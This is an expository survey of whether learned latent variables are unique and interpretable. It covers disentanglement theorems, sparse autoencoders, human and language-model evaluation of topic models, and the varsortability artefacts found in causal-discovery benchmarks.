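Many researchers hoped that neural networks could find separate, meaningful variables in unlabelled images, such as one for an object's colour and one for its size. They called this disentanglement, meaning that a change in one real factor should change only one learned variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about both the data and the learner.

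Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors, **z**, with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which **z** and *f*(**z**) have exactly the same distribution, although every part of *f*(**z**) depends on every part of **z**:

$$f(\mathbf z)\ \text{has the same distribution as}\ \mathbf z,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\ \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

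Suppose a program turns variables **z** into images, and *f* is an invertible function that thoroughly mixes those variables. A second program could take *f*(**z**) as its input, undo *f*, and then run the first program. Both would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so nothing in the images shows which program made them. If a method that uses only the images finds the first program's variables, it has found a mixture of the second program's variables.

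Rotating independent Gaussian factors with equal variance mixes them into new coordinates that are also independent. Other independent factors can be mixed by converting each one to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, rotating, and converting back. Suppose colour and size are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, an object with colour 0.9 and size 0.5 has new coordinates 0.82 and 0.82. If its size rises to 0.9 and its colour stays the same, the coordinates become 0.97 and 0.50. Changing size alone changes both coordinates, even though across all objects they are as independent and evenly spread as colour and size were.

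The theorem allows any relation between the factors and the images. Every known way of restoring uniqueness restricts that relation or adds another kind of data.

### What restores a unique answer

One way to make latent factors identifiable from data is to assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar rederive this result, which Comon published in 1994. Two independent factors that are evenly spread between −1 and 1 fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. At the diamond's left and right corners, the vertical coordinate must be zero, so the rotated coordinates are not independent and the analyst can reject them. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same at every angle, so the analyst cannot tell which rotation is correct.

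Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose *x* is the roll of a fair die, and *y* is *x* plus 0 or 1 on the toss of a coin. The uncertainty about *y* is the same for every *x*, but the uncertainty about *x* depends on *y*. If *y* is 1 then *x* must be 1, but if *y* is 4 then *x* could be 3 or 4. So an analyst who assumes that noise is independent of the cause can conclude that *x* causes *y*. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the two directions fit equally well when the variables are Gaussian and the model is linear. They also warn that non-Gaussian factors aren't enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. The analyst then needs additional data, such as measurements over time or another observed variable that changes how the factors behave.

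Changes between environments can provide that extra information. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) describes recovery from data from several environments, provided the causal mechanisms among the hidden variables change enough from one environment to another and the way those variables produce the data stays fixed. An earlier result it cites needs at least 2*n* + *e* + 1 environments to recover the undirected links among *n* hidden variables, where *e* is the number of links. That is 33 environments for ten variables with twelve links and 5,001 for a thousand variables with three thousand links, and recovering the directions takes more.

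Experiments on the hidden variables are more informative. In a perfect intervention, the experimenter cuts a variable off from all its usual causes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 theorem that, for linear models, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough to identify the model and, in the worst case, necessary. A model with a thousand hidden variables could therefore require a thousand experiments.

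Changing several variables at once can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that for linear models this number need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, even if nobody knows which variables each experiment affected. The main condition is that, for any two variables, some experiment affects the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Thirteen experiments can meet this condition for a thousand variables if each variable responds to a different set of six, because there are 1,716 such sets and any two of them each contain an experiment the other lacks. For a million variables, 23 experiments are enough. The proof also requires data at two levels of noise, with the variables' noise changing by different ratios. So scale alone doesn't rule out a unique answer, but somebody has to be able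 to disturb the hidden variables. Biologists can do this by switching off combinations of genes, but it is less obvious how to do it for the hidden variables behind a trillion words of text.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity in a sparse autoencoder can also guarantee uniqueness, but only for some dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has separate entries for "royal", "female" and "queen", and the "queen" entry points in the same direction as the sum of the other two. If two entries may be active at once, nobody can tell whether activity in that direction means "queen" or "royal" plus "female".

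The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of entries that are redundant as a group, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, cancels out. In the example it is 3. If at most *k* entries are active at a time, the classical condition for uniqueness is

$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

To prove uniqueness, suppose that two different lists of strengths, **z** and **z′**, each with at most *k* non-zero entries, give the same sum. Then *D*(**z** − **z′**) = 0, and **z** − **z′** has at most 2*k* non-zero entries, so in some group of at most 2*k* columns of *D*, one column is a combination of the others. The condition rules this out, because it requires that no column be a combination of fewer than 2*k* others.

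The spark condition determines which entries are active once the dictionary is known. Squires and Ravikumar show that it also determines the dictionary, up to order and scale, if the data are an exact linear mixture and contain enough varied examples of every combination of *k* entries. They add that the usual sparse autoencoder lacks this guarantee because it doesn't impose the spark condition.

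Checking the condition is also impractical. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used dictionaries of 4,096 entries with 40 active at once, which is small by current standards. Testing every group of 80 entries would still take about 10¹⁷⁰ checks. These checks could be skipped for an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error and exactly *k* active entries, because it must satisfy the condition. But the standard design that Nelson and colleagues trained on a small language model still had an error of 0.166, on activity scaled to length 1.

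Nelson and colleagues also proved that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different entries on the same input, as in the "queen" example. Nelson and colleagues offer a more practical condition that covers only the combinations found in the data. For any two inputs, the entries activated by either one must be nearly at right angles to each other. If the reconstruction error is also small and the entries occur in varied enough combinations, two trained autoencoders must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the strengths. Variety requires, among other things, that no two entries always occur together.

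These results take the network's activity as given. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask why a trained network's activity should be a sparse mixture of meaningful variables. They assume *n* hidden variables, at most *k* of them active at once. An unknown but reversible function turns these variables into an input such as an image. The input's label depends on the hidden variables only through a shorter list of *n′* weighted sums, and a network learns to predict the label.

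They proved that, if the network's representation has at least *n′* dimensions, the part the classifier uses is a linear function of the hidden variables in every best solution. If the original weighted sums satisfy the spark condition, so do the learned ones, because both lose the same information. The true values of the hidden variables are then the only *k*-sparse explanation of the network's activity. With fewer than *n′* dimensions, the best solution is in general nonlinear, and the guarantee no longer holds. They also give conditions under which each neuron matches one hidden variable, without needing a dictionary. These include activity that is never negative, a penalty on strong activity, and exactly as many neurons as variables.

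This gives a good reason why sparse autoencoders might find real variables, but it assumes that training reaches the best possible solution. The autoencoder must also learn the dictionary from the activity alone, and in the paper's simulations it did this less well as more variables were active at once. The most important assumption is that the world really has a sparse set of underlying variables, and Zhou and Klindt write that whether it does is perhaps "a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

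### From theorems to trained models

The impossibility theorem concerns what data alone can guarantee, so it leaves open whether practical methods succeed on real data. Every practical learner also has built-in biases that come from its architecture, training objective and the path its training takes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that some models may settle on the disentangled solution, because real data have structure that the theorem doesn't account for. That is a reasonable hope, but the biases have to suit the data, and the data alone can't show whether they do. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, the random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

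Most of the positive theorems assume unlimited data and conditions that hold exactly. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists four assumptions behind algorithms that learn arrows by testing for independence. One is that effects never cancel. Suppose *Y* = 2*X* plus noise and *Z* = 3*Y* − 6*X* plus noise. *X* affects *Z* both directly and through *Y*, but the two effects add up to zero. A perfect test will find *X* and *Z* independent, and the algorithm will delete the real arrow from *X* to *Z*.

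The algorithms also assume that every test gives the right answer, which Averin and colleagues consider the most fragile assumption in practice. A thousand variables make 499,500 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, a single round of tests at the usual 5% error rate would leave about 25,000 false links. Later rounds would remove some of these, but tests also miss real links, and a missing link can lead the algorithm to point other arrows the wrong way. One advantage of these algorithms is that a reader can trace each link to the tests that kept it, even if those tests were wrong.

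There is still little theory about learning hidden causal variables from finite data. Lee and colleagues know of only one earlier work with error bounds. In that work, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

### Unique variables without names

Even when the assumptions hold, identifiability may not pick out the one true set of concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it instead fixes a class of explanations that the available evidence can't separate. Which explanations fall into the class depends on what the researcher can vary. In their example, a researcher can tell which of two iron filings is magnetised by using a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them.

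Some methods recover whatever varies between pairs of text passages, with a guarantee that the result is unique. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, such a method won't separate the two. A researcher who labels the result "sentiment" will be wrong even though the guarantee holds, and more data of the same kind won't expose the mistake.

Some uses can tolerate more ambiguity than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier works with any linear remix of the variables, that steering a model needs only the right group of variables, and that editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual ones. They also consider the objection that many methods already work without any guarantee, and reply that these methods often fail on new data and that an identifiability theorem would at least show which assumption to check. This reply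 is persuasive when somebody can check the assumption, as with sentiment and topic, but less so for the assumption that concepts are sparse, which nobody knows how to test directly.

These theorems guarantee recovery of the variables only up to reordering, so the user gets variables without names. A proof can match the recovered variables to the true ones, but a user doesn't have the true ones to compare them with.

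Uniqueness does indirectly help with naming. As long as a rotated solution fits equally well, "maths ability" doesn't refer to anything definite in the model. Once the solution is unique, the name refers to a specific variable, and two people who disagree about it are at least talking about the same variable, although there may be no word for it in any language.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to make the human reader part of the definition of interpretability. They define it by four symmetries, where a symmetry is a change that leaves something important the same:

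1. A person who translates the input into human terms and reasons from there should reach the same answer as one who runs the model and translates its output.
2. The model should keep the information that the task needs and discard the rest.
3. Its variables should keep their meaning in translation, so that "red" in the model covers the same objects as "red" does for the person.
4. Its form should be one that the person can reason with. A student who knows only linear formulas can't follow a quadratic one, but a researcher can.

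The second requirement exists partly because nobody could check the first one case by case. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. The third requirement sets a standard for names, and the fourth concerns structural interpretability, so a model needs both kinds of interpretability to meet this definition.

Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to a concrete failure. They also worry that researchers who look only for structure that suits people will miss structure that the model depends on. The third requirement also sets a standard for a translation but doesn't supply the translation. Barbiero and colleagues count concept bottleneck models as meeting this requirement by construction, but the crows that all counted as black-winged show that a variable can still fail to match its name. To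 find out whether "red" covers the same objects for a model and a person, researchers have to test both.

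## Experiments with human readers

Topic models suit this kind of test because anyone can look at a topic's most probable words and try to say what they have in common. Researchers used to do this informally, by printing a few good topics in a paper. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber et al., 2009) replaced that with two tasks that have right and wrong answers.

### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

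Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together:

1. The experimenter picks a topic at random and takes its five most probable words, such as "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow".
2. The experimenter adds an intruder, such as "apple", which is improbable in this topic but probable in some other one. Without the second condition, readers might spot the intruder just because it is a rare word.
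3. A program shuffles the six words, and the reader picks the one that doesn't belong.

The score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of readers who pick the intruder. Someone who guesses will be right one time in six, and readers can't do much better than that with unrelated words like "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire".

Topic intrusion tests whether the model matches topics to documents sensibly. The reader sees a document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the document's main topics according to the model. The fourth, which the reader has to find, is chosen at random from the topics to which the model assigns a low probability for that document.

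Chang and colleagues scored this second task by how far the reader's choice was from the model's. In examples from their slides, the model estimates that the intruder makes up 5% of the document. A reader who picks the intruder scores log(0.05/0.05) = 0, one who picks a topic that makes up 15% scores log(0.05/0.15) = −1.1, and one who picks a topic that makes up half the document scores −2.3.

This score can rate a poor model above a good one. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2017) showed this with a deliberately bland model, which grouped words by similarity and gave every topic nearly the same share of every document, so any choice a reader made scored close to zero. On Associated Press news articles, the bland model averaged −0.12, much better than the −0.78 of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model. But readers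 found the intruder only 39% of the time with the bland model, compared with 84% with LDA, so the share of correct answers is a safer measure.

### Better prediction with less meaningful topics

Chang and colleagues compared three types of model that make different assumptions about the mixture of topics in a document. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest, fits each document's mixture separately. LDA assumes all mixtures come from one distribution, in which the topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model allows for topics that tend to occur together, as genetics and medicine might.

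They fitted each type with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They left out proper nouns because early trials that included them had required too much general knowledge. Eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, did each set of ten tasks for 7 to 15 cents.

They also held back a fifth of the documents to test how well each model predicted unseen text. One measure was the average probability a model gave to the words in these documents. On this measure, the correlated model did best in three of the six comparisons, LDA in two and pLSI in one. Another measure was how high the model ranked these words within the whole vocabulary, and on this the correlated model did best in five of the six.

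The models' ranking on the human tasks was the reverse of their ranking on prediction. The correlated model generally did worst on both tasks, and LDA was usually the best at word intrusion. The scores for pLSI fell as the number of topics grew, perhaps because it was overfitting the training documents. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to get slightly lower human scores.

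The test may have slightly underrated the correlated model. Chang and colleagues suggest that its result could be explained by topics that often occur together, because an intruder from one may seem to belong in the other. The result still undermines the assumption that a model's variables become more meaningful as its predictions improve.

One LDA topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight readers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. In the other task, readers and the model agreed easily on the Wikipedia article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, but disagreed on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

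### An automatic substitute for readers

These results left developers without a convenient way to compare models. Prediction had turned out to be a bad guide, and experiments with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Most developers settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

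The score is 1 if the words only occur together, 0 if they occur independently and −1 if they never occur together. The probabilities come from word counts, usually within a ten-word window, in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia.

In a made-up example, a program looks at a million windows. "Bedroom" appears in 2,000 of them and "bath" in 1,000, so by chance they would appear together in about two. If they appear together in 200, that is 100 times as often as chance predicts, and their NPMI is log 100 / log 5,000, or 0.54. "Taxes" appears in 4,000 windows, 16 of them with "bedroom", which is twice the 8 expected by chance. The NPMI of that pair is log 2 / log 62,500, or only 0.06. A topic's coherence score combines the NPMIs of all the pairs among its top words, which is 45 pairs for ten words.

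In 2014, Lau and colleagues reported that automatic coherence scores correlated with human judgments, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. Developers then stopped asking people to judge their topics. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models and claimed better coherence than earlier models, and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. Three quarters didn't specify which reference collection they had used to compute the score, although the choice affects the result.

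The evidence from 2014 also came from older models. Many neural models start from numerical representations of words that already reflect which words occur together, so such a model could get a high NPMI without describing the documents any better.

So Hoyle and colleagues used human readers to compare LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, with fifty topics per model from Wikipedia and fifty from the *New York Times*. They calculated that they needed at least 15 people per topic to detect realistic differences, so the eight in the 2009 study were too few. Some readers did word intrusion, and others rated topics from 1 to 3.

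D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA came second. The human results were much closer, with D-VAE doing better on intrusion and LDA getting better ratings. The two kinds of evaluation differ partly because NPMI favours obscure topics, whose rare words seldom occur apart. Readers said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE.

Hoyle and colleagues then estimated how often an automatic score would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from their pool, treated them as the output of two models, and compared the automatic result with the human one. The best score was C_V, a relative of NPMI that uses a wider window, but about a fifth of the significant differences it found were absent from the human judgments. For NPMI, the share was between 31% and 48%, depending on the texts and the task.

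The mismatch can be larger in specialised fields. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of topic model fitted to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science, with philosophy students as readers. Top2Vec had the highest C_V scores, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the students found the fewest intruders in its topics (69%). They found the most (90%) with BERTopic, which had the second-lowest C_V. Some models happened to get intruders that were closer in meaning to the topic, but correcting for this didn't change the ranking.

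Topics that change over time are also hard to evaluate with word counts. A topic about digital technology might begin with "desktop", "software" and "internet" and end with "smartphone", "app" and "cloud". In *When Lexical Change Misleads*, Karakkaparambil James (2026) had three people judge 120 such topics from two models. The correlation between an automatic coherence score and the human ratings ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, depending on the model and the collection of texts. Without human ratings, a developer couldn't tell how well the score matched people's judgments for a particular model and collection.

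### Coherent topics and correct ones

Even the tests with human readers measure something narrower than interpretability. When readers find the intruder word, it shows that the other words bring a common idea to mind. But the readers never see the documents, so the test doesn't show whether that idea is the right name for the topic.

One LDA topic in the 2021 study illustrates the difference. Its top words were "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of readers found the intruder, barely better than guessing. But Hoyle and colleagues recognised the words as typical of the newspaper's property listings, which give a home's rooms, its taxes and how many weeks it has been on the market. The topic corresponded to a real kind of article, and its words seem unrelated only to readers who don't have that kind of article in mind.

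A D-VAE topic of words from death notices, such as "condolences", "mourns" and "board_of_directors", also scored 23%, but readers who rated the same topic gave it 2.6 out of 3. So the two human tests can give conflicting results for a topic as well as for a model.

The opposite error also occurs. In the bland model that Bhatia and colleagues built, one topic consisted mostly of forms and synonyms of a single word, such as "prohibited", "forbid", "prohibiting" and "prohibits". That topic is easy to name, and the model had the highest NPMI of the five they tested, but the model's topics described the articles poorly.

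A topic's name needs to be correct when someone draws conclusions from it. A political scientist might use a topic model to test whether donations from drug companies make politicians talk more about healthcare. If the topic named "healthcare" is really about medical research, the conclusion is wrong, even if the topic's words are closely related.

*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that comes closer to this use. A reader studies 15 keywords and seven documents from one topic and writes a label. The reader then rates how well each of seven other documents fits the label, from 1 to 5, and ranks them. A topic scores well if these judgments match the share of each document that the model assigned to that topic. Unlike word intrusion, this tests whether a label fits documents the reader hadn't seen when choosing it.

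The experiment used Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress, with eight topics from each of three models. LDA, in an implementation about twenty years old, did at least as well as the two newer models. Some BERTopic topics on Wikipedia had negative correlations, meaning that readers tended to think documents with larger shares of the topic fitted it less well. NPMI had essentially no relation to how well a topic did, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01.

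Readers also agreed with each other less about the bills. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on ratings of fit was 0.55 to 0.71 for the three models on Wikipedia, but only 0.31 to 0.37 on the bills. A pilot test with groups of articles based on Wikipedia's own categories reached 0.80, so people can do the task consistently when the groups are clear. The pilot didn't include bills, so the lower agreement could mean that the bills had worse topics or that they are harder for a layperson to sort.

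### One topic, several names

Intrusion tests also rely on the assumption that a good topic means the same thing to everyone. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to label five topics each and explain their reasoning. The topics came from papers on language processing, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and online questions about software design. Readers saw the 25 most probable words for each topic.

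The word list for one Senate topic began with "freedom", "religious", "american", "history" and "rights", and included "cuba" and "war" further down. One reader named the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government" and doubted that the Cuban words belonged. Another named it "Spanish-American War" and was puzzled by the religious words. Each name fits part of the list, and neither reader could tell from the list which was more accurate.

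Hingmire and colleagues explain such cases by anchoring. A reader forms an idea from a few striking words, then adjusts it to fit the rest, often not by enough. Which words are striking depends on the reader's memory and experience. In 2024, some readers connected a topic about foreign relations with the current war in Ukraine, although they knew the speeches were several years older. Another reader saw "zika", "ebola" and "abortion" in a topic and labelled it "African Aid".

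The order of the words also influenced some readers. One who had labelled a topic "Logical entailment" said they might have chosen a different label if its name had been at the top of the list. So the model's ranking can affect the name a reader chooses, even when the set of words stays the same.

The study is small, and one author alone analyzed the readers' explanations, so it can't establish how common each bias is. It does show that a fluent, confident label may depend heavily on who wrote it, which nobody will notice if only one person names each variable.

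### Language models as raters

Few people will rate thousands of topics, so researchers have tried giving language models the same tasks. In *PROXANN*, Hoyle and colleagues left out each human rater in turn and checked whether the model's ratings or that person's were closer to those of the remaining raters. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary human rater. When rating how well individual Wikipedia documents fit a topic, GPT-4o mini had a 56% chance of doing at least as well as a random person, compared with 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

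The language models did less well at ranking whole topics from best to worst. Most of their correlations with the human ranking were below 0.5. But a single person's ranking correlated about as weakly with everyone else's, so the task itself is probably noisy.

Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one person with a language model is not the same as replacing a panel. Disagreement among several people about a topic is a strong sign that something is wrong with it. A model that imitates a typical reader gives only one answer, which doesn't show their disagreement.

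A topic's words can be rated as closely related even when readers disagree about the topic. Hingmire and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate how closely related the words were in each of the 15 Senate topics, on a scale from 1 to 3. It gave the freedom topic a 3 all five times, though readers agreed less about that topic than about any other. It gave a topic about student loans an average of only 2.2, though readers agreed about that one the most. Both topics scored 3 when the prompt also described the task and the speeches.

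Models newer than GPT-3.5 also agree unevenly with human readers. Karakkaparambil James asked GPT-5.5 whether the beginning and end of a changing topic were about the same thing. On three collections of texts, its answers had correlations with human answers of 0.50 to 0.72 for topics from one neural topic model, but 0.45, −0.09 and −0.19 for topics from an older type of model. Agreement was also weakest for the topics whose vocabulary had changed most, where a second opinion would be most useful. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only 20 topics.

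A good language model can therefore replace one human rater on a task where researchers have already compared its ratings with people's. For a new kind of topic, they still need to make that comparison before the model's ratings can show that the topic is interpretable.

### Does a larger model defeat its readers?

The experiments on topics provide little evidence about how the number of topics affects interpretability. Chang and colleagues thought that finer topics were less useful to people, but the topic intrusion scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed between 50 and 150 topics. Prouteau and colleagues found that students identified every intruder when BERTopic had 10 topics and 82% of them when it had 54, while LDA did better with 54 topics than with 10. Prouteau and colleagues concluded that they would need far more annotations to determine how the number of topics matters.

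These tests also take one topic at a time, so they don't measure how hard it is to understand many at once. Prouteau and colleagues tried to test one part of that difficulty, whether people can tell neighbouring topics apart. Readers saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. Half the words were in bold, and when there were two topics, the bold words all came from one of them. Even with this help, agreement between readers was only fair, at 0.27 after allowing for chance. The researchers had chosen the most similar pairs of topics, but a model with thousands of topics is likely to have many such pairs.

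*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied size more directly, though with a simpler model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people used a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the multipliers, and the rest saw only the prediction. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

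People who saw the two-input formula with its multipliers were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely than others to follow its predictions when those were good. The formula greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the multipliers were less likely to correct for this.

The likely reason is that the extra numbers distracted them. The difference almost disappeared when the experimenters added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and it shrank when people made their own estimate before seeing the formula. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the open eight-input formula gave the worst results of all. People guessed its predictions less accurately than those of the same formula with its workings hidden.

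This result casts some doubt on the idea that visible structure helps people find errors. Every input had a plain and correct name, the arithmetic was elementary, and there were only eight terms. However, the participants were laypeople making a series of quick estimates. The experiment didn't test engineers with a day to trace one mistake, who might benefit from seeing the multipliers.

Experiments on people reading Bayesian networks are smaller. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide case and four kinds of explanation generated from it. Eleven said the network itself gave the most insight, more than chose any of the explanations. This is some support for explicit structure, especially as only three claimed even a basic knowledge of such networks. But participants complained that nobody had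 told them what the arrows and percentages meant. The researchers recorded whether people felt they understood, but didn't check whether they were right.

*Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (2022) summarises earlier experiments in which people solved conditional probability problems better after training with diagrams and tables of counts. The problems were about the size of the sprinkler example.

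Following a longer chain of evidence is harder. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) compared three ways of explaining a network's conclusions. Participants took a median of 25 minutes to complete the questionnaire, which required a lot of concentration. One method confused some participants because they couldn't see why it disregarded part of the evidence. Each of these two studies used a single network, so neither shows how understanding changes with network size. The 2024 paper notes that networks used in practice are normally bigger than the one it tested.

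## Tests against a known right answer

A network can be easy to follow even when its arrows point the wrong way. Experiments with readers don't catch this error, so researchers also run learning algorithms on data whose true structure they know, usually because they generated the data themselves. For Bayesian networks, these tests mostly check the links, because the measured variables already have names, while for sparse autoencoders they check whether the learned variables are the right ones.

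### A clue in the simulated data

In a typical test, a program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random strength and generates data to match. A learning algorithm gets only the data, and researchers count how many arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse to correct its answer. By 2020, newer algorithms such as NOTEARS and GOLEM were doing very well on these tests. They give every possible arrow a weight and adjust all the weights together to fit the data, while penalising loops.

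Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to a side effect of the simulations. Suppose that X₁ has variance 1, that X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise of variance 1, and that X₃ is X₂ plus more noise of the same kind. The variances are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1)=1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_2)=1+1=2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X_3)=2+1=3$$

Sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order. If the noise is Gaussian, the chain X₁→X₂→X₃ is Markov equivalent to its reverse, so the independences in the data don't determine the direction, but the scale of the data does.

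Reisach and colleagues call this property varsortability, the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. The chain has three directed paths (X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and X₁ to X₃), and all three run from lower to higher variance, so its varsortability is 1. But variance depends on units. If the variables are lengths in metres, recording X₁ in centimetres raises its variance to 10,000. X₁ then sorts last and varsortability falls to 1/3, although the causes haven't changed. Standardising the data (rescaling every variable to variance 1) brings varsortability to 1/2, and sorting is then no better than guessing.

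Algorithms that minimise squared error pick up this clue without anyone intending it. For a single arrow, the total error is the variance of the supposed cause plus whatever variance remains in the effect once the cause is known. For X₁ and X₂ it comes to:

| Scale of the data | Error for X₁→X₂ | Error for X₂→X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Both in metres | 2 | 2.5 |
| X₁ in centimetres | 10,001 | 5,002 |
| Standardised | 1.5 | 1.5 |

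The true arrow has the lower error in the original units and the higher error after the change to centimetres. The two arrows have equal error on standardised data.

Researchers had been generating data in ways that made the clue very strong. In a common set-up, which Reisach and colleagues copied, arrow strengths lie between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Two thirds of them are above 1, and an arrow that strong normally gives the effect a higher variance than the cause. Variance also accumulates along longer paths. Average varsortability in Reisach and colleagues' simulated graphs was above 0.94.

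To test how well an algorithm could do using only the clue, they wrote a deliberately simple one called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which earlier variables point to each later one. On the original data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise across variables did far worse, and recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. A version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise did better on standardised data than on the original, probably because its first training steps on the original data tend to favour arrows from high variance to low. Algorithms based on independence tests shouldn't be affected by standardisation, because those tests don't depend on units.

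Standardised data can still contain clues to a chain's direction. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, whatever the units. The noise stays the same size while the signal grows, so neighbouring variables become more closely correlated further down the chain. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern identifies the direction of simulated chains better than chance, even on standardised data.

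Real variables needn't follow either pattern. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the size of the miss may vary much less than the player's distance. In a well-known set of protein measurements, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The algorithms' scores on these data didn't follow the pattern from the simulations.

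Researchers still use test data of this kind. In *Causal Discovery via Bayesian Optimization*, Duong, Gupta and Nguyen (2025) restrict their experiments to models whose graph can be identified from data, such as the linear Gaussian model with equal noise in every variable. This is a fair test of whether an algorithm can find an answer that exists. But changing the units of one variable breaks the equal-noise assumption, so a good score is weak evidence that the algorithm will work on data with no natural common scale.

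### Perturbed genes

Real data with a known causal graph are rare, but biologists can partly make up for this by disturbing genes one at a time. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from measurements of gene activity in about 325,000 human cells of two types. In most of the cells, experimenters had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to suppress a single gene, covering 622 genes in leukaemia cells and 383 in retinal cells. In theory such data should help a great deal, because interventions can distinguish between causal networks that look the same in observational data.

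Nobody knows the true network for these genes, so the benchmark uses two substitutes. The first is a comparison with databases of known interactions, which are incomplete and biased toward well-studied genes. The second is a test on a fifth of the cells, which were held back from training. For each predicted arrow from gene A to gene B, a program compares B's activity in cells where A was suppressed with its activity in untouched cells. The average shift measures the actual strength of the predicted effects. To estimate the rate of missed effects, the program also samples pairs that the predicted network leaves unconnected and counts how often suppressing A changes B anyway.

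Algorithms that used the interventions did no better than those that ignored them. For example, GIES, which extends the older algorithm GES to learn from interventions, didn't outperform it. Two methods that use no causal theory were near the top. GRNBoost, which ranks links by how well one gene's activity predicts another's, came first for leukaemia cells and second for retinal cells. Sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues had designed only as a warning, came third for leukaemia cells and first for retinal cells.

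Most of the algorithms also couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues split the genes into groups, ran each algorithm on one group at a time and merged the results. Splitting creates hidden common causes, because a gene in one group may affect two genes in another. Raising the share of perturbed genes from a quarter to all of them didn't reliably help either, as none of the four algorithms that used interventions improved by 10% in both cell types. Genes also regulate each other in loops, which an ordinary Bayesian network can't represent.

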